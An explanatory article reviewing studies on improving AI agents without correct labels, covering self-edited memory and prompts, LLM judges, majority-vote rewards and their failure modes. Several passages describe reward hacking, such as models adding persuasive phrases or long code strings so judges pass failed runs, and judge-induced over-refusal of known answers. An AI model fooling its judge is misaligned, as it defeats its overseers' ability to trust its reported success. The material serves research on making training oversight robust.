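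The same study tested an agent that writes database queries and keeps its past answers as examples. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory and 54.0% when the agent graded its own memories. It reached 56.9% when the system also lowered the grades of memories that were probably wrong, which it identified using evidence other than the correct answer. Self-grading therefore helped despite its errors, and the additional evidence more than doubled the gain without labels. Asadolahi and colleagues reconcile this with ReasoningBank by arguing that self-graded memory helps when answers that look right usually are right, and becomes risky when they aren't.

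### When correct verdicts aren't enough

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They gave the editor the true pass or fail result of each run because they found a prompted judge too noisy. Over three repetitions on WebArena, the average success rate rose from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

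The benchmark normally orders its tasks from easy to hard. When Ye and colleagues shuffled them, the agent with memory scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without it. The editor's verdicts were still correct, so bad labels can't explain the gap.

One cause was bad advice about the environment. The editor often recommended using an API, which lets programs exchange data directly, but this agent could only operate a browser. The editor couldn't learn that from a "fail" alone. Adding detailed rubrics, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of it recovered 31% of the loss. For a developer who can provide only one, labels aren't necessarily more useful than a better description of the environment.

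Tests of such methods also need repeated runs. In 17 of 24 comparisons, adding one of two memory methods made the results vary more from run to run. Early luck affects which lessons the agent stores, and those lessons affect later runs. Ouyang and colleagues' gains of 5 to 8 points are larger than most of this variation, but they came from weaker agents. GPT-5-mini without memory scored higher on the same 684 tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with ReasoningBank.

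### What if the labels are wrong?

If a language gradient worked like a real gradient, training on wrong answers would make an agent worse. Melcer and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using three sets of questions:

- GPQA Diamond, which covers expert-level science
- Web of Lies, whose puzzles ask which characters tell the truth
- Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented mathematical operations

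Each run started from a plain prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and made ten edits, each based on three training questions. Some runs used the correct answers, some used plausible wrong ones, and some used none. In Multistep Arithmetic, for example, the program made wrong answers by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the right answer. The researchers ran each version 30 times without validation, and five times using a validation set to decide which edits to keep.

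| Comparison | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of correct ones | No significant loss | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| No answers instead of correct ones | No significant loss | Significant loss without validation | No significant loss |
| Asking a model to improve the prompt, with no training questions | Significant gain over the starting prompt | No significant gain | Significant gain over the starting prompt |

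Missing answers did more harm than wrong ones on Web of Lies, possibly because a wrong answer still shows the editor what an answer looks like. Claude often gave up on these puzzles and replied "unknown", when the right answer was usually yes or no. Even a wrong answer of "yes, no, yes" would suggest to the editor that the puzzle has a solution.

In another version, a prompted critic judged the agent's replies, and the labels served only to improve the critic's prompt. One critic marked replies right or wrong, and the other scored them from 0 to 100. This is close to training with a judge that has learned from labels but doesn't see them when judging. Wrong labels again caused no significant loss with either critic. On Web of Lies without validation, the agent did significantly worse with the 0–100 critic than with direct feedback. With validation, it seemed to do better than with direct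 feedback, but the difference narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance.

When Melcer and colleagues went through the same 30 training questions ten times, accuracy on those questions was about the same at the end as after the first pass. A neural network trained for a long time on so few examples would usually memorise them. The prompts didn't learn the wrong answers either. In *STEVE* (2026), by contrast, repeated training on difficult examples helped at first and then lowered accuracy, which the paper describes as overfitting. Feedback on failed answers improved a prompt, while feedback on correct ones made it worse. If that holds generally, an editor needs feedback on which answers failed, even if it is never given the right ones.

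One of the best prompts for Web of Lies contained an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early, because the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This is false, since "unknown" is sometimes correct. The rule came from a critic that wrongly insisted three characters all told the truth, when it was impossible to determine whether one of them did. The editor turned this mistake into a general rule, and accuracy rose because when Claude answered "unknown", it had usually given up.

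When the editor was given the correct answers directly, it usually wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown". That advice was more accurate but less effective, because Claude often followed it only partly. The milder prompt would still be better for a user who needs to know when a puzzle has no solution. The stricter prompt's higher score reflects how rare such puzzles are in the test.

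### How much does the wrong-label test prove?

Melcer and colleagues attribute the improvement to edits that mostly fix the format of the answer and give general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep the reply short enough to finish. Such advice doesn't depend on the answer to any particular question. The gains from simply asking for a better prompt and the early plateau in training both support this view.

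But the test could have missed real harm. With 30 runs of each version, it had a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians call a large effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With five runs, as in the validated versions, the chance of detecting even the large effect was 12%, so the lack of a significant loss in those versions is very weak evidence that they caused no harm.

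General advice also had plenty of room to improve the starting prompts. Training-Free GRPO, by contrast, began with an agent that already had a working set-up, and the lessons its model wrote without attempting any problems didn't help. In that experiment, the correct answers contributed something that general advice could not. Melcer and colleagues also tested only one model, on questions it answered in a single call, rather than agents that use tools over many steps.

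### What information reached the editor?

The findings conflict less if we treat the label as one of several sources of information. The table uses the DeepSeek models' offline results where the studies can be compared directly.

| Task | What the editor had without labels | Share of the labelled gain it kept |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Code, error messages and data from the apps | 87% |
| Formula | The question and the model's calculation | 86% |
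| FiNER | The document and the model's choice of category | 5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Five attempts, with the results of any code they ran | 26% and 19% |

On AppWorld, the agent doesn't know how the apps work, but it can learn this by using them. On FiNER, it doesn't know how experts assign the categories, and it can learn this only from the labels. The AIME agent also runs code, but the output can't show that the agent has misunderstood the problem. Improvement without labels depends on whether the feedback can reveal the agent's mistake, not on whether the agent has tools. The Formula results fit this explanation less well, since DeepSeek-V3.1 kept most of its gain without labels but GPT-5.1 kept less than a third.

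The magazine agent could make both kinds of mistake. If its query is so long that the search finds nothing, the editor can identify the problem from the empty results and recommend shorter queries without being given the answer. But when the search returns a page that names the wrong magazine, the trace may contain nothing that contradicts it, and the editor may recommend trusting that page in future.

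This also explains why wrong labels can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A wrong label does no harm if the editor learns only "show your reasoning" from it, but if the editor records a specific fact, such as which category a type of expense belongs to, the error will carry over to every similar question. The wrong-label test included no task that depended on such facts. ACE's fall to 66.7 under constant bad advice shows that a playbook can do real damage.

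"Label-free" therefore doesn't fully describe an experiment. *GUARD* (2026) more precisely calls its method reference-free. The agent and its reviewer never see correct answers, tests or official rubrics, but they do receive descriptions of the available tools and the benchmark's training tasks, which already show the agent what it needs to practise.

Checking each edit on separate tasks would limit the damage from bad lessons. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) found that the performance of methods that keep changes without such a check varies widely between benchmarks, because the same mechanism adds both helpful and distracting text. The check needs a trustworthy score, so a developer with only a few dozen labelled tasks might do best to save them for the check and let the editor learn from unlabelled runs. Melcer and colleagues found that the number of candidates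 also matters. On Web of Lies with a critic, choosing among five new prompts at each step beat training without validation, but checking a single new prompt did not.

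## What does a judge without labels teach a model whose weights are trained?

In text editing, the editor can learn from an error message or an empty search result even when the judge's verdict is wrong. Weight training uses only the score, so the judge's mistakes directly affect the weight updates. The harm depends mainly on whether those mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Random and repeated errors

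Suppose that a run succeeds with probability *p* and that the judge gives a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. It passes failed runs at a rate *a* and fails successful runs at a rate *b*. A successful run then earns 1 − *b* on average and a failed run earns *a*, so the expected reward is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.48, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.62. The judge's errors shrink the difference from 0.20 to 0.14, but the better agent still gets more reward. It does so as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1.

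The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to pass every failure. Suppose instead that the magazine agent can name any well-known women's magazine, falsely claim that the search results confirm it, and get a pass 80% of the time. An agent that always does this never succeeds, yet its average reward is 0.80. An agent that tries to answer properly would have to succeed on about 86% of questions to match that, because (0.8 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.86. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore get more reward from the false confirmation than from trying to answer properly.

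An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this weakness. If only 2% of the untrained agent's failures are of this kind, they raise the judge's overall false-positive rate from 20% to about 21%, but training then makes such failures common.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for random errors. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replace the verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with (verdict − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* is the share of failures the judge passes and *b* is the share of successes it fails. The average of this corrected reward equals the true success rate. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. They estimated the rates on 2,520 tasks held out from training, then trained agents that operate desktop computers. Training on the corrected reward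 raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agents, and by 5.1 points over training on the raw verdicts.

The correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so GRPO's group advantages would cancel it. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method in which the size of the reward can matter. The correction also doesn't fix repeated errors. The false confirmation would still earn 0.86 after correction, more than the 0.60 for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time.

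### Answering or saying "I don't know"

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared many kinds of grader in 814 training runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory, without tools, or reply "I don't know". Because these tasks produce no agent trace, the study tests what a model learns from verdicts, not how well a judge evaluates an agent's run.

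An answer that the grader accepted scored 1, a rejected answer scored 0, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

The table gives results for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Yue and Vance used only those about the best-known subjects. The true reward is what the trained model would earn on new questions if the grader made no mistakes, multiplied by 100. The last two columns come from a separate test on the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and give the share of capitals that the model knew before training and refused to name afterwards.

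| Grader during training | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without it, normal threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, accepting 50% of answers | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
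| The same, accepting 35% of answers | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference answer | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| The model's own majority vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

The Qwen3.5-9B rows compare the same judge with and without the label. With the reference answer, the judge improved both models by 5 to 7 points. Without the reference answer, at the normal threshold, the judge improved them by a point or less. It accepted a third of Qwen's wrong answers and about half of Llama's, so the models had little reason to say "I don't know". After this training, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

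Yue and Vance tried to fix this with a stricter judge. The judge returns a probability that an answer is correct, so they raised the threshold for acceptance until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 50% setting helped Qwen but hurt Llama. Since 83% of Llama's answers were right, a judge that accepts only 35% of them has to reject more than half of the right ones, however well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

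The judge with the reference answer also did better than string matching against the answer key. The difference was largest on NQ-open, another set of questions, where string matching rejected 37–39% of the right answers. Llama trained with string matching learned to refuse 70% of new questions and scored 59.8, below its untrained score of 61.1. With the reference-based judge, it scored 65.1. Training with labels can therefore make a model worse if the program that applies them is too rigid.

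Sonnet, a much stronger model, did about as well without reference answers as the smaller judge did with them. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as right in the final scores, so those scores may favour it slightly. Still, the result suggests that a judge doesn't need labels when it can produce the right answers itself.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen3.5-9B judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% chance of being right, because this setting accepted only answers above 98%.

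A right answer of this kind therefore scored about 0.08 (1/12), while "I don't know" scored 0.5. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, including that of the Roman Empire, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It refused to name only 1% of the present-day capitals it knew, and still gave Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the judge's decisions at a more lenient setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They changed only the verdicts on the twelve questions. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them. In a stricter version, copied from a Mistral judge, four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse 85%.

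The Llama models trained with the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the models gave the right answer for 94% of them.

The loss did not show in the usual averages because the ordinary test contained only 11 former capitals that Llama knew. In the experiment with the twelve verdicts, Llama refused 8% of all test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 6% when it rejected them. A developer choosing by refusal rate would have picked the damaged model. Yue and Vance found the damage only because they wrote questions about 270 former states. They later saw a similar loss on questions about which country a place is in.

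A panel of five judges didn't help, although it told right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. When Yue and Vance made the panel as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-capital questions. A vote removes errors that only one judge makes, but these judges often made the same errors. When one of four judges rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

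Verdicts on single answers had much less effect on new questions than verdicts on a whole category. If a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model learned that answer for that question only. Correct verdicts also had little effect on other questions, and a well-informed grader led to about one extra corrected answer per 100 new questions. These results may understate what labels can teach an agent, because an agent can learn a procedure, such as how to search, that helps with every question. Yue and Vance did find that the form of an answer carries over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave long answers to new questions too.

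### Majority votes as rewards

The last row of the table uses no judge. Before training the model, Yue and Vance sampled 32 of its answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the label. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Over six combinations of model and question set, this method scored an average of 0.2 points lower than training with the answer key.

The exception was Qwen on the TriviaQA questions, where the vote scored 3.4 points lower than the key. Qwen was overconfident there, and its answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 votes solved the problem, but a developer needs labels to find the right threshold. A set of 100 labelled questions is too small, since the threshold estimates here ranged from 15 to 31 votes.

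Other researchers use majority votes to train models on reasoning problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that training without labels often recovers most of the gain from true labels, although true labels still work better. It argues that this happens because each update combines many problems, so errors that pull the model in different directions tend to cancel.

On a single problem, however, the vote rewards whichever answer is already most common. If the magazine agent answers "Sassy" 60% of the time and "BUST" 40%, training on the vote pushes "Sassy" towards 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves this for majority-vote rewards in general.

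*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies a worse failure, in which accuracy improves at first and then falls while the reward approaches its maximum. Often the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. This happens only when training uses many problems. Because they all update the same weights, a change that makes one answer slightly more likely on every problem also gets that answer more votes on every problem, and the next update strengthens the change. In a small model, removing this shared influence eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

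The two explanations are compatible, because averaging over many problems cancels errors that differ between problems and reinforces an error they share. Yue and Vance's vote probably avoided the collapse because they took it once, before training, so the labels couldn't change with the model. None of the 18 runs with the 20-vote rule collapsed.

Some remedies need no labels. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives weight to all of the model's answers, not only the most common one, and penalises attempts with low confidence. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) keeps the vote but encourages variety, so that the model can still find other correct solutions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) instead used true labels to find the problems on which the vote was wrong and removed them from training. This greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that a developer with few labels should use them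 to check doubtful votes.

### When training finds the judge's weaknesses

A prompted judge can also help for a while and then mislead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and grade its own solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with true labels.

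As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge accepted the solutions. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

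Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found no such early gain on the same benchmark. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in 12 pairings of model and judge, and none raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. When trained with true labels, the larger model gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no clear gain. Both models had already trained on worked solutions, so they probably had less room to improve than a base model without that training.

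How far accuracy fell depended heavily on the quality of the judge. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy stayed at 61% and acceptance rose from 66% to 78%. Even this judge accepted a fluent solution that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

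In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers. After training, it passed 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false-positive rate *a* in the error-rate formula rose from 0.65 to about 0.91, so a rate measured before training was out of date. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

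Judges from other developers also accepted the wrong answers. A panel of three that required unanimous approval still passed 55% of them. But when a judge had to write down its own answer before using the model's, the false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. The rate stayed at zero throughout training when this method was used as the reward.

Zhou deliberately kept the trained model's accuracy low by stopping it from writing out its reasoning. The judge could reason, and it could solve about 93% of the problems that the model got wrong. A judge no stronger than the agent would have no such advantage. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, most judges did worse when given their own wrong answer as the reference.

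A judge that reasons before grading may resist reward hacking for longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with non-reasoning judges led to severe reward hacking, whereas models trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. But their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster. The models may have found a better way to write or a trick that works on both judges, and we can't tell which from another language model's score.

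A rubric has similar limits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced reward hacking but didn't end it. When the rubric left out an important kind of failure, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model.

### Evidence from language agents

Label-free rewards have produced strong agents. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent on live websites, where no program can check most tasks. The agent first imitated 412 successful runs by Qwen3-VL-235B, a model almost 60 times its size. It then practised on about 2,200 tasks, and GPT-4.1 judged each run from the task, the agent's reply, its actions and recent screenshots.

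The trained agent completed 67.0% of the tasks on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark and 64.0% on DeepShop, more than the large model it had imitated. Imitation alone probably wouldn't achieve that, so the agent likely learned something from the judge's verdicts. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts and cost about $545. Yang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that matched GPT-4.1 and removed this cost.

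They had no true labels to compare with. The phone-agent experiment on MobileJudgeBench did, and training with its rule-based checker produced a better agent than training with any of the three judges. *GSAR* (2026), another study of phone agents, found that a judge with many false positives gave overly optimistic rewards and produced less reliable agents. Its own judge was more accurate, and that judge's rewards closely followed those of hand-written rules. *ZeroGUI* (2025) found that false positives did more damage than false negatives, and it can require several verdicts to agree before a run earns a reward.

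*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) allows a closer comparison of rewards with and without labels. It trains a model to predict what an environment, such as a website, will return after an agent's action. In one version, the judge saw the true result and chose which of two predictions was closer to it. In another, the judge decided, without seeing the true result, whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training with the second reward barely converged because the judge rejected too many good predictions, including some identical to the true result.

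Agents can also attack the judge more directly than a model that only answers questions can. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put long strings of increasingly complicated code into its tool calls. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which then marked failed runs as successful. The researchers added a general check of the output's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

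### A judge tested on the wrong runs

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) shows how a judge can pass its test but still fail when used for training. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft on the left half of a landing pad. The agent was a small neural network, not a language agent, but its training signal came from a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which read short descriptions of several flights and ranked them.

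Before training, Yu tested the judge on pairs in which one craft had landed on the left and the other on the right. It chose the left landing 98% of the time. Yet in the first experiment, all five training runs ended with the craft crashing on every flight.

The test had covered successful landings, but an untrained craft almost always crashes. Early in training, the judge had to choose the better of two crashes. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so a crash at full speed could look like a landing that nearly worked.

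Adding those details raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%. On nearly equal crashes, its accuracy stayed close to chance, at 53%. In the new training runs, the judge got only 60–69% of comparisons right. The craft learned the new requirement, and 99% of flights that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when training used correct comparisons.

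Yu's other experiments on the lander show that random errors can do harm even though they don't change which behaviour earns more on average. When Yu flipped a random 25% of correct comparisons, the average final score fell from 262 to 70. The same share of errors did almost no harm when they fell on comparisons between nearly equal flights. An extra model that estimated how promising each situation was also protected training from random errors, so a method that averages out noise can matter as much as a better judge.

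### Remedies

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the late collapse in their training by putting the correct answer in the judge's template for 10% of training questions. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly, which is surprising because the judge could still be fooled on the other 99%. The logarithmic reward may partly explain this. If the judge sees the correct answer and gives a wrong one a 0.01% chance of being right, the reward is −9.2, compared with −0.1 at a 90% chance. Rentschler and Roberts didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a labelled question could produce a much larger update than an unlabelled one. A judge that only passes or fails runs might need more labels.

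Yu's and Zhou's results mean that a developer should repeat the judge's accuracy test during training, using the agent's current runs. The clearest warning sign is a pass rate that rises while accuracy on a labelled sample stays flat. The sample also has to be varied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54.

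A further step is to retrain the judge. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, a method that keeps training its reward model on the web agent's current runs, so that the training data includes the agent's new tricks. They still consider keeping a judge reliable over long training an open problem.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which of a judge's known weaknesses a model will exploit, so that developers can reject a bad judge before training begins. But Wang's attempt to predict how badly a model would fool three new judges during training was inconclusive, so this screening can't yet replace checks during training.

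Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections separately for each kind of question before training. They include only answers that the untrained model gives consistently. Because these answers are mostly right, the count needs no labels. At the strictest setting, the judges rejected 75% of such answers about former capitals, compared with 46% of all such answers with Llama and 39% with Qwen.

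The count isn't a reliable forecast, though. With the strictest judges, it ranked the categories Llama would later refuse fairly well (a correlation of 0.65), but at the more lenient setting the correlation was only 0.14. So a developer also has to test enough questions in each category after training. For a web agent, the categories might be tasks that need a login, that involve a date, or that the website makes impossible. If the judge has taught the agent to give up on one category, an average over all tasks may not reveal it.
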